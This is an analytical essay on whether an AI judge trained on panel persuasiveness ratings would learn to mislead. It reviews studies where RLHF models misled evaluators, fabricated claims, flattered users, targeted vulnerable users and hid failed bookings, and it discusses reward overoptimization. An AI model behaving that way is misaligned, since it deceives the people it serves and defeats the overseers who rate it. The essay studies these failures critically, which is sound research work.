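For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. They conclude that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because of flaws in the training reward, rather than because of reinforcement learning as such.

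Human approval hardly improved, though, and in some cases it fell. Training rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, so its explanations were often unconvincing and readers tended to mark themselves unsure. A developer who trained an adjudication model only on correct rulings could likewise end up with a more accurate model that does worse on the Henry Test than a rival trained on persuasiveness ratings. The programming result was more encouraging. A program needs no supporting argument, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated when judging programs from the correctness-trained model.

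### A dispute over missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two problems with the reading task. The reward models scored each answer and argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model being trained saw only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. When asked to check, GPT-4o judged that this shortened text lacked enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of the examples.

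A model in that position can mostly only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, about 98% of the answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped.

The researchers then gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a newer model that could handle longer text, Llama 3.1. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The reward rose too, so higher rewards now went with better answers.

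It isn't clear which change was responsible. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-text problem but kept the other changes, the model stayed close to chance, yet its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They define reward hacking as reward rising while correctness falls, so they count it as absent from this run too. That definition is too narrow for the Henry Test, because a model whose ratings improve while its rulings stay at chance is already a serious failure. Flat correctness is also what Wen and colleagues had reported.

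The original experiment's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text of the story either. The researchers reply that those judges had other help in working out which argument was right. They also point out that the original paper presents the setup as ordinary RLHF and never mentions the missing text. Their complaint is fair, because although developers do sometimes give evaluators too little information, a reader of the paper would have assumed that the model had at least been given the text it was answering questions about.

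Correctness improved in the run that rewarded it. If that run used the same shortened passages, the missing text can't have made the task entirely unlearnable.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Their results undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF generally teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that people who had the full passage accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models. The programming result also largely holds, although about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the training limit and lost their endings. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss in readability.

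Of the two problems with the reading task, the rater's lack of the full text is more likely to recur with an adjudication model than the writer's. A competent developer would give the model the whole case file, since current systems can read very long documents. It is much easier to imagine a panel member rating an opinion without seeing the record, which would put them in the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the writer and the rater, or to neither, so their runs can't show what happens when only the writer knows the record. In that situation the model could learn to answer correctly, but the rater would still have trouble rewarding correct answers.

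### Selecting replies that change minds

The evaluators in these experiments were trying to decide what was true. Volokh's panelists would instead report whether they agreed, which is closer to what political persuasion researchers measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 UK adults stated their views on a political issue before and after talking with a language model. The policy questions had no answer key, but software could check the models' factual claims, as it could check many of those in a judicial opinion on a contested case.

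The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method is a form of best-of-n selection, much as Volokh imagined it. With openly available Llama models, selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A model with eight billion parameters became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

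A loss of about two points is small, and not every kind of persuasion training caused one. When the researchers trained the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points, but persuasiveness didn't reliably improve. For commercial models, which had already gone through their developers' training, selecting replies with the reward model added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produced more uniform replies, so the reward model had less variety to select from.

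Other comparisons showed larger losses of accuracy. A later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hadn't published how the two versions' training differed, so we can't conclude from this comparison that pressure to persuade caused the errors. Accuracy was also lower when the later GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, the most persuasive of eight strategies. With that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other strategies.

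It seems that the models persuaded people by making more claims, and that many of the extra claims were wrong. In the combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation and six or seven in the most persuasive kind.

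When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that false claims aren't inherently more persuasive than true ones. But if the two are about equally persuasive, a developer who relies on persuasiveness ratings has no reason to remove false claims, and training that rewards making more claims will tend to produce more errors.

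The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to legal opinions. The participants were having a conversation, and in the same experiments a conversation shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a single 200-word message did. A legal opinion is also a single message, though much longer, and the panel can't respond with questions.

### Competing for an audience

Hackenburg and colleagues mostly selected among models' replies without changing the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models on an audience's choices. They had two models, each with about eight billion parameters, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each source text, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the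 model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

The trained models beat their untrained versions more often than not, winning up to 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked each message for problems such as claims that the source didn't support. Rates of bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem that El and Zou charted, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

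The headline figures make the effect look larger than it was. El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. If the model wrote one post for each of the 1,024 evaluation articles, that would be about 17 posts before training and 49 after. In the same task, the other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose for a model whose sales had hardly improved, so the increase doesn't always accompany greater success with the audience.

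El and Zou checked one of their results with people, who preferred the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated readers therefore carried over to real ones, at least in sales. This matters for the Henry Test because a developer could train an adjudication model on simulated judges long before any retired judge read an opinion. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much dishonesty to expect, because a sales pitch has no opposing case to answer and shoppers have less reason than judges to compare it with its source.

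### Would retired judges resist?

Volokh responds to worries about manipulation mainly by arguing that retired judges' experience would protect them from it. The evaluators in these experiments were less experienced, and most had less time.

| | Volokh's panel | Evaluators in the experiments | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Retired judges | Experienced readers, programming students and members of the public | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared listeners who knew more and less about an issue |
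| Time | Probably far more than ten minutes per opinion | Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program | Wen and colleagues used fixed limits and didn't vary them |
| Access to sources | Up to the organisers | The full passage, or a way to run the program; in political conversations, mainly what the model told them | Chandna and colleagues varied what the reward model saw, but not what people saw |

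The evidence on expertise is indirect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and humans tried to change people's minds about UK policy in online conversations. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade but didn't train them to do it. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

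The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue. It was 7.0 points among people near the bottom quarter for prior knowledge and 5.4 points among those near the top quarter. This supports Volokh's reply only weakly, because it compares the AI with human persuaders and doesn't show whether knowledgeable people rejected more false claims. Survey participants who follow politics also differ greatly from retired appellate judges.

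Listeners were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Judges should do better on points of law, which they know and can look up, but they might not do better on the facts of an unfamiliar lawsuit if they had only the opinion to go on.

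Some of the AI's advantage over people came from speed. That part shouldn't carry over to a Henry Test, because a human judge has weeks to write an opinion and can include as much evidence as any program. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The persuasive effect also faded. In a follow-up of people from the policy conversations, most of them about ten months later, the average shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The Henry Test wouldn't measure that fading if panel members gave their ratings soon after reading.

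The experience that Volokh describes may also protect against the wrong technique. In the 2025 experiments, a model persuaded fewer people when told to reframe an issue in moral terms, or to draw out the listener's own experiences, than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Facts and evidence worked best. A judge who has learned to distrust a tearful closing argument has usually also learned to respect an opinion that cites many authorities and refers often to the record. A model trained on that judge's ratings would learn to supply such citations and references, whether or not they were accurate.

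Expertise could still change the outcome if it made honest opinions the easiest way to earn a high rating. For example, if the panel always recognised the controlling precedent, training would push the model towards citing it. The run in which accuracy rose to 72% is encouraging because the rater could finally compare each answer with the story. If that access made the difference, court systems should worry less about the panel's shrewdness than about whether its members have the record, the briefs and the time to use them.

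The programming students are the closest match to an expert panel in these experiments. They knew their subject and could test the programs directly, but training the model still raised the share of wrong programs they accepted from about three in ten to nearly half. The students had only ten minutes each, and retired judges would probably accept fewer flawed opinions at first. That might not last, because training shifts the opinions toward whatever the panel rates highly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had not supplied the ratings used in training, so replacing the panel before the final examination wouldn't necessarily help if the new members tend to miss the same things.

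## Would the model learn its panel's views and write to them?

Panel members have opinions as well as blind spots, and a model trained on their ratings can learn both. It might learn what researchers call *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the person rating or addressing it whatever the evidence, and so reach the result the panel already favours. It might also learn *tailoring*, changing an argument's content or style to suit a particular reader.

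In the late-filing case, a sycophantic model would let the suit go ahead because its panel thinks filing deadlines are unfair to injured people. A model that only tailors would dismiss the suit for every reviewer, but might give one a close reading of the statute and another a discussion of why defendants need protection from old claims. Such tailoring is mostly harmless, and human lawyers do it routinely. Under Volokh's selection rule, though, a model that tailors freely will decide the same case differently for two reviewers if the most persuasive opinion for one allows the suit and the most persuasive opinion for the other dismisses it.

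### How ratings alone can teach the panel's views

The model can learn what its evaluators like from their ratings, even if the developer never tells it who they are. Suppose ten evaluators rate opinions about statutes. Seven are textualists, who think courts should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. Three are purposivists, who give more weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve. Each evaluator accepts 80% of the opinions that follow their own method and 30% of those that follow the other. So that each case has a correct answer, suppose also that the legislature has told courts to read half of its statutes by their text and half by their purpose.

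A textualist opinion wins the agreement of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of the panel on average. A purposivist opinion wins only 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. The model's score therefore depends on its strategy:

| What the model does | Average acceptance | Opinions that use the correct method |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the text in every case | 65% | 50% |
| Follows whichever method is correct | 55% | 100% |
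| Gives each evaluator an opinion in their own method | 80% | 50% |

A model that follows only half of the legislature's instructions scores ten points higher than one that follows them all. If human judges average 60%, only the higher-scoring model passes the Henry Test.

More generally, let $m$ be the share of the panel that favours the majority's method, and let members accept a fraction $a$ of opinions in their own method and $b$ of the rest. An opinion in the majority's method then beats one in the minority's method by

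$$(2m-1)(a-b).$$

The advantage here is 20 points. It disappears if the panel splits evenly and doubles to 40 points if nine of the ten agree.

The example leaves out that real judges would care about the legislature's instruction. This might add a fixed bonus to the acceptance of any opinion that uses the correct method. In the cases that call for purpose, the correct opinion would then get 45% plus the bonus, against 65% for the textualist one, so it would come out ahead only if the bonus exceeded 20 points. The bonus probably would be that large for a well-known instruction, but it might not be for one in the definitions section of an obscure statute.

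Training can turn this moderate lean into a nearly fixed rule. Suppose evaluators compare a textualist opinion with a purposivist one, choose the one they accept, and toss a coin if they accept both or neither. Textualists will choose the textualist opinion 75% of the time and purposivists 25% of the time, so the panel as a whole will choose it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices, without data on who made them, would score textualist opinions about 0.4 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the AI judge starts out using each method equally often, training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1$ makes 60% of its opinions textualist, matching the panel's preference. With a weaker penalty, the share rises to about 83% at $\beta = 0.25$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$.

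The highest-scoring strategy is to give each evaluator the kind of opinion they prefer, which requires some clue about who is reading. Volokh's panel wouldn't provide one, since all ten members read the same text, but training might. To save judges' time, a developer could send each draft to a single reader, and might send cases from a given court to judges who used to sit there. The court's name in the case file would then predict the reader's taste, and the model would earn higher ratings by writing to that taste, even though nobody had labelled any reader a textualist.

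Even without such a clue, the model can write for everyone at once, for example by arguing in every case that the text and the purpose lead to the same result. If this persuaded 75% of the textualists and 60% of the purposivists, acceptance would average 70.5%, higher than with either method alone. Text and purpose often do agree, but when they don't, one of the two arguments must be wrong, and training on the ratings would teach the model to hide the disagreement.

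### Evidence of sycophancy

Researchers have mostly measured sycophancy in chat assistants, by having a user reveal an opinion and checking whether the assistant's answer changes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They also abandoned correct answers when the user merely expressed doubt. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

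To see whether human ratings could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. A statistical model then used the labels to predict which reply people had preferred, and was right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

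By the arithmetic of the ten-evaluator example, a kind of reply that people prefer 56% of the time, six points above chance, would make up about 92% of the output at $\beta = 0.1$ if the replies differed in nothing else. Real replies differ in many ways at once, and Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they measured the effects of optimization. Reinforcement learning on the reward model behind Claude 2 made the assistant give more sycophantic feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. Best-of-n selection with the same reward model, applied to another version of Claude, reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but by less than selection with a version of the reward model that the researchers had prompted to value truth. Some sycophancy was also present before the reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

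The same researchers asked crowd-workers to compare replies to a user who held a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained the error, and the other agreed convincingly. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues expected the workers to be more reliable because they were not the user and had no mistaken belief of their own to defend. A panel member who has spent thirty years on one side of a legal argument lacks that advantage.

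OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is a company's account of its own mistake and not a controlled experiment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

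The testing before the release is at least as relevant to the Henry Test. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who reacted well. Its other evaluations also looked generally good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Retired judges might feel similar unease about a polished opinion. But under Volokh's rule they report only whether it persuaded them, so a panel member who agreed with the ruling but felt vaguely suspicious would count the same as one who simply agreed.

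Newer models still drop their stated answers when users object. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, covering every stage of training they could obtain. The behavior was largely absent from the base models, which had only learned to predict text, but appeared in every version that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this doesn't isolate the effect of ratings either. When the user's objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An AI judge with that weakness would be as easy to talk out of following a controlling precedent as out of a close judgment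 call.

Sycophancy may also be several different problems. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs looked alike, and a classifier given only the text identified the type with 57.8% accuracy, but the model's internal activity separated the types perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. A fix that works on one type may therefore not work on the others. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticized studies for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

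None of these measurements would detect the always-textualist model. They measure whether answers change when somebody states a view, but that model learned the panel's view during training and gives everybody the same answer. Its lean would show up only in a comparison with an answer key or with a second model trained on a different panel's ratings.

### Evidence of tailoring

OpenAI observed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawn update, that one default personality can't suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users. An assistant can reasonably adapt to each of them. But a court is supposed to treat like cases alike, so adaptation that would improve an assistant could be a serious fault in an adjudication model.

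Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on approval can teach a model to tailor its answers to the user. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the model acted as a therapist, and the user described a temptation, such as returning to drugs. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

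The descriptions of gullibility made the target easy to find, but the model still learned to target the minority when the descriptions contained a different distinguishing detail. It needed only a detail in the text that correlated with the ratings, and a court's name in a case file could be one. In another task, the model inferred users' politics from how they phrased a question and learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme their views.

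An auditor could easily miss this kind of behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason privately before replying to a susceptible user, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for that user's well-being. A court that inspected an AI judge's private reasoning might likewise find a sincere-looking legal argument for each tailored ruling.

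The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations, which often helped. But in a travel-booking task where users couldn't see whether a booking had gone through, the original training had taught the chatbot to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to deceive users more subtly, by talking them out of the trip.

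Williams and colleagues simulated these users and designed their feedback to be exploitable. Similar behaviour appeared in other models of up to 27 billion parameters. More important for the Henry Test, they point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will evaluate it, so it can learn only what works on them on average. They make an exception for raters who talk to the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them. Volokh suggests that officials considering an AI judge might give it follow-up cases and see whether its opinions persuade them. A model could learn a good deal about a senator from the cases the senator chose.

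How much an AI gains from knowing its reader is less clear. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), participants debated online against either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation, but had no reliable advantage without them. But in the much larger political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization added less than one percentage point of opinion change on average.

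The smaller estimate is probably the better guide to what a model can do with a stranger's age and party, but it may be too low for judges. A retired judge may have published hundreds of opinions, which reveal far more about how they read statutes than their age does, and a language model may have been trained on those opinions. If the model knew which judge would be reading, it would have far better information than the models in either experiment.

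In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024), Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects courts to use AI to tailor opinions to their readers. He asked ChatGPT for an essay in favour of the income tax, then asked it to revise the essay to persuade libertarians, which it did in seconds. He also recalls a hypothetical he devised with Alicia Solow-Niederman, in which an AI adjudicator learns from social media that the losing party likes the Rolling Stones and consoles them with the song "You Can't Always Get What You Want". The song might make the loser feel better, but it is irrelevant to whether they should have lost. For contested subjects such as gun rights, Re imagines several maximally persuasive opinions, each suited to a different constituency, and thinks AI authors might produce them without being asked.

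### When should an AI judge share its panel's philosophy?

Volokh accepts that evaluators' views will influence what persuades them. Evaluators will disagree about textualism and purposivism, whether rules should be predictable or flexible, and which outcomes are good. He expects developers to respond with rival AI judges that take openly different approaches, and which program wins a Henry Test might depend on who sits on the panel. For a supreme court, the panel might consist of elected politicians, or of experts whom voters choose for their judicial philosophies. The panel could include politically charged cases in the test. Human nominees usually decline to say how they would rule in such cases for fear of committing themselves, but that concern wouldn't apply to a program.

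He considers this no worse than the way presidents and senators choose human judges, and thinks it matters in only a minority of cases. About half of the US Supreme Court's decisions in the years he looked at were unanimous, and more than two-thirds had at most two dissenters. If people worry that an AI court would change direction every time it was replaced, he suggests giving panel members staggered eighteen-year terms.

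This is a reasonable defence of choosing a textualist program on purpose. If no higher authority has settled how to read a statute, the program has to follow somebody's philosophy, and it may as well be that of people the public can identify and replace. Litigants would know what to expect and could frame their arguments accordingly. The defence is weaker for a program that becomes textualist through training. In the ten-evaluator example, nobody decided that 98% of opinions should be textualist. A developer could sincerely advertise the program as neutral, and voters would have had no chance to object.

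The defence fails completely where the law already prescribes the method. A panel that prefers textualism has no authority to impose it on statutes that the legislature has told courts to interpret by their purpose. A panel's dislike of deadlines also doesn't justify allowing the late suit when a controlling decision requires dismissal.

A judge should also apply a philosophy consistently, whichever side it helps. Suppose a panel of committed textualists tends to sympathise with employers, and accepts purposivist opinions more readily when an employer wins. A model trained on the panel's ratings could learn to read the law's words strictly when that favours the employer, and to put the law's purpose above its wording when it doesn't. Each opinion might look respectable by itself, and the pattern would be visible only across many cases.

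Researchers can test whether judges' sympathies influence their legal conclusions in this way. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, an officer had alerted a family-counselling centre, and participants had to decide whether this violated a law on disclosure. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. Among members of the public with egalitarian and individualist values, 52% found a violation in the first version and 60% in the second.

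Neither the judges' nor the lawyers' answers followed their cultural values, even though the judges disagreed along cultural lines about the risks of climate change and legalizing marijuana. The law students were almost as biased as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from this kind of bias, but only during legal reasoning.

This is good evidence for Volokh's choice of retired judges, and stronger than the general claim that judges can resist rhetoric. It also suggests that a developer shouldn't use cheaper raters for the training data. A reward model trained on law students' ratings, for example, could learn a political bias that the judges on the final panel don't have. A panel of elected politicians would also lack the judges' protection against bias, unless its members happened to have enough legal experience.

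The judges in the study, however, analysed the problems themselves rather than rating finished opinions, and nobody had searched thousands of drafts for one that would sway them despite their training. The study also tested cultural values, not legal method, and seven textualists with no political bias could still outvote three purposivists.

The protection also covers only legal reasoning, which adds to Volokh's doubts about opinions that rest on predictions. The risk questions that divided the judges in Kahan and colleagues' sample were predictions of much the same kind. A model trained on these judges' ratings might write neutral legal analysis and then support it with whatever forecast suited the views of most of the panel.

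### What if readers stop trusting persuasive opinions?

A developer could try to train the model out of these habits. Re considers requiring that AI tools write only for a legally minded audience, or for a reader with middle-of-the-road politics, and not cater to partisan groups. He sees several problems. Judges disagree about what purpose opinions serve, so any such rule would favor some judges' views over others'. It might interfere with judicial independence, and it would be hard to enforce once the tools were widely used. It would also make opinions less persuasive, which would lower their scores in a Henry Test, so a developer who adopted the rule voluntarily could lose to one who didn't.

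Re thinks readers may end up protecting themselves. Writing a convincing legal argument now takes training and time, so people have some reason to be impressed by one. He predicts that once anyone can generate a good argument for either side of almost any contested case, readers will learn that the quality of an opinion is weak evidence that it is right. He expects them to stop reading opinions and look instead at things such as who made the decision, what commentators they trust think of it, and its likely consequences. Re acknowledges that this is speculation, and he also describes a more hopeful outcome in which strong arguments on both sides make the right answer plain.

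If panel members do become cynical, clever wording and tailored arguments would stop working on them, but the Henry Test would then mostly measure whether they liked the result. They would have little else to go on, because the test hides who wrote each opinion and a hypothetical case has no commentary to consult. Suppose the seven and the three in the earlier example now disagree about which side should win, and each member accepts 90% of the opinions that reach their preferred result and 10% of the rest. Opinions reaching the majority's preferred result would then have a 32-point advantage, compared with 20 points for opinions using the majority's preferred method. The model would gain less from tailoring and more from sycophancy, and an honest opinion for the other side would have little chance of winning over the majority.

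## What happens when a model grades the drafts in place of the panel?

Training on persuasiveness ratings needs far more ratings than a human panel can give. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Each step used at least 1,024 drafts, so a full run needed more than 1.2 million scores. Ten retired judges who each read 20 opinions a day, 250 days a year, would need about 25 years to give that many scores.

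A developer would use perhaps a few thousand of the panel's ratings to train a *model grader*, an AI model that scores outputs in place of a human evaluator. Some graders are ordinary reward models, and others are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. The panel may not see the trained judge's opinions until the final evaluation.

### Panel errors and grader errors

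The panel can misjudge an opinion, and the grader can misjudge the panel. If merit and ratings are on the same scale, the score that training raises is

$$\text{predicted rating} = \text{merit} + \text{panel error} + \text{grader error}.$$

The grader's score for an opinion is the sum of the opinion's merit, panel error (the amount by which the panel overrates the opinion) and grader error (the amount by which the grader overestimates the panel's rating). Training rewards the adjudication model for increasing any of the three, and merit may be the hardest to increase.

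In the late-filing case, the draft that omits the appellate decision benefits from panel error, and a perfect grader would predict its high rating. A draft can also benefit from grader error. If opinions with long footnotes happened to do well in the panel's ratings, the grader might give its highest score to a draft with forty footnotes about the history of filing deadlines, which every panel member would find tiresome.

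The panel would reject the footnotes in a Henry Test, but it can't catch its own errors. Improving the grader therefore makes the model more likely to pass, but the model's rulings may be no more correct than before. Most research on model graders aims to reduce grader error.

### How far can a developer optimize against a grader?

The standard measurement of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimization is the stage at which the grader's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Tracing that stage with human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of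 those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For best-of-n selection this depends only on the number of drafts:

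$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

It comes to about 1.4 for ten drafts, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n selection, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Roughly, $\alpha$ governs how much the first steps of optimization help, and $\beta$ governs how quickly further steps undo the gain.

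Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the best number of drafts would be about 43, and the whole gain would disappear at about 180,000 drafts. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 before running that experiment, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards.

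Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data helped too, but reward models of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Each member of a panel of ten would have to make about 200 comparisons before the grader was useful, although newer models may need fewer. Making the optimized model larger had less effect than one might expect. A six-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

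Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimization produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They doubted that their models could manipulate a grader on purpose, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

The gold model in this experiment stands in for the panel, and there is no separate measure of legal correctness. The experiment therefore captures the grader's errors in predicting the panel's ratings, but not the panel's own errors about the law. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and give the example of human raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their curves therefore predict when the panel's ratings would start to fall, but the drafts' correctness could stop improving much earlier.

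Some training methods skip the grader and train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

### Would more ratings or a better grader help?

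More ratings help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Optimizing harder can still help while $K$ is the smaller term, but once the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to pick out better answers, and further optimization mostly finds errors. Doubling that data limit requires making the logarithm four times as large, so if $2pM$ is 1,000, it would have to grow to about a trillion.

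The derivation assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the law on human ratings or on a model that training actually changes. If it holds there, the first few thousand comparisons from a panel of judges would help much more than the next hundred thousand, and a court system couldn't avoid overoptimization by hiring more judges.

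Liu and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with modern language models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores and used them as graders. Graders that gave a score without reasoning first led to the familiar failure, in which most of the models trained on them ended up with the maximum score from their grader while their gold scores collapsed. A larger grader delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent the collapse.

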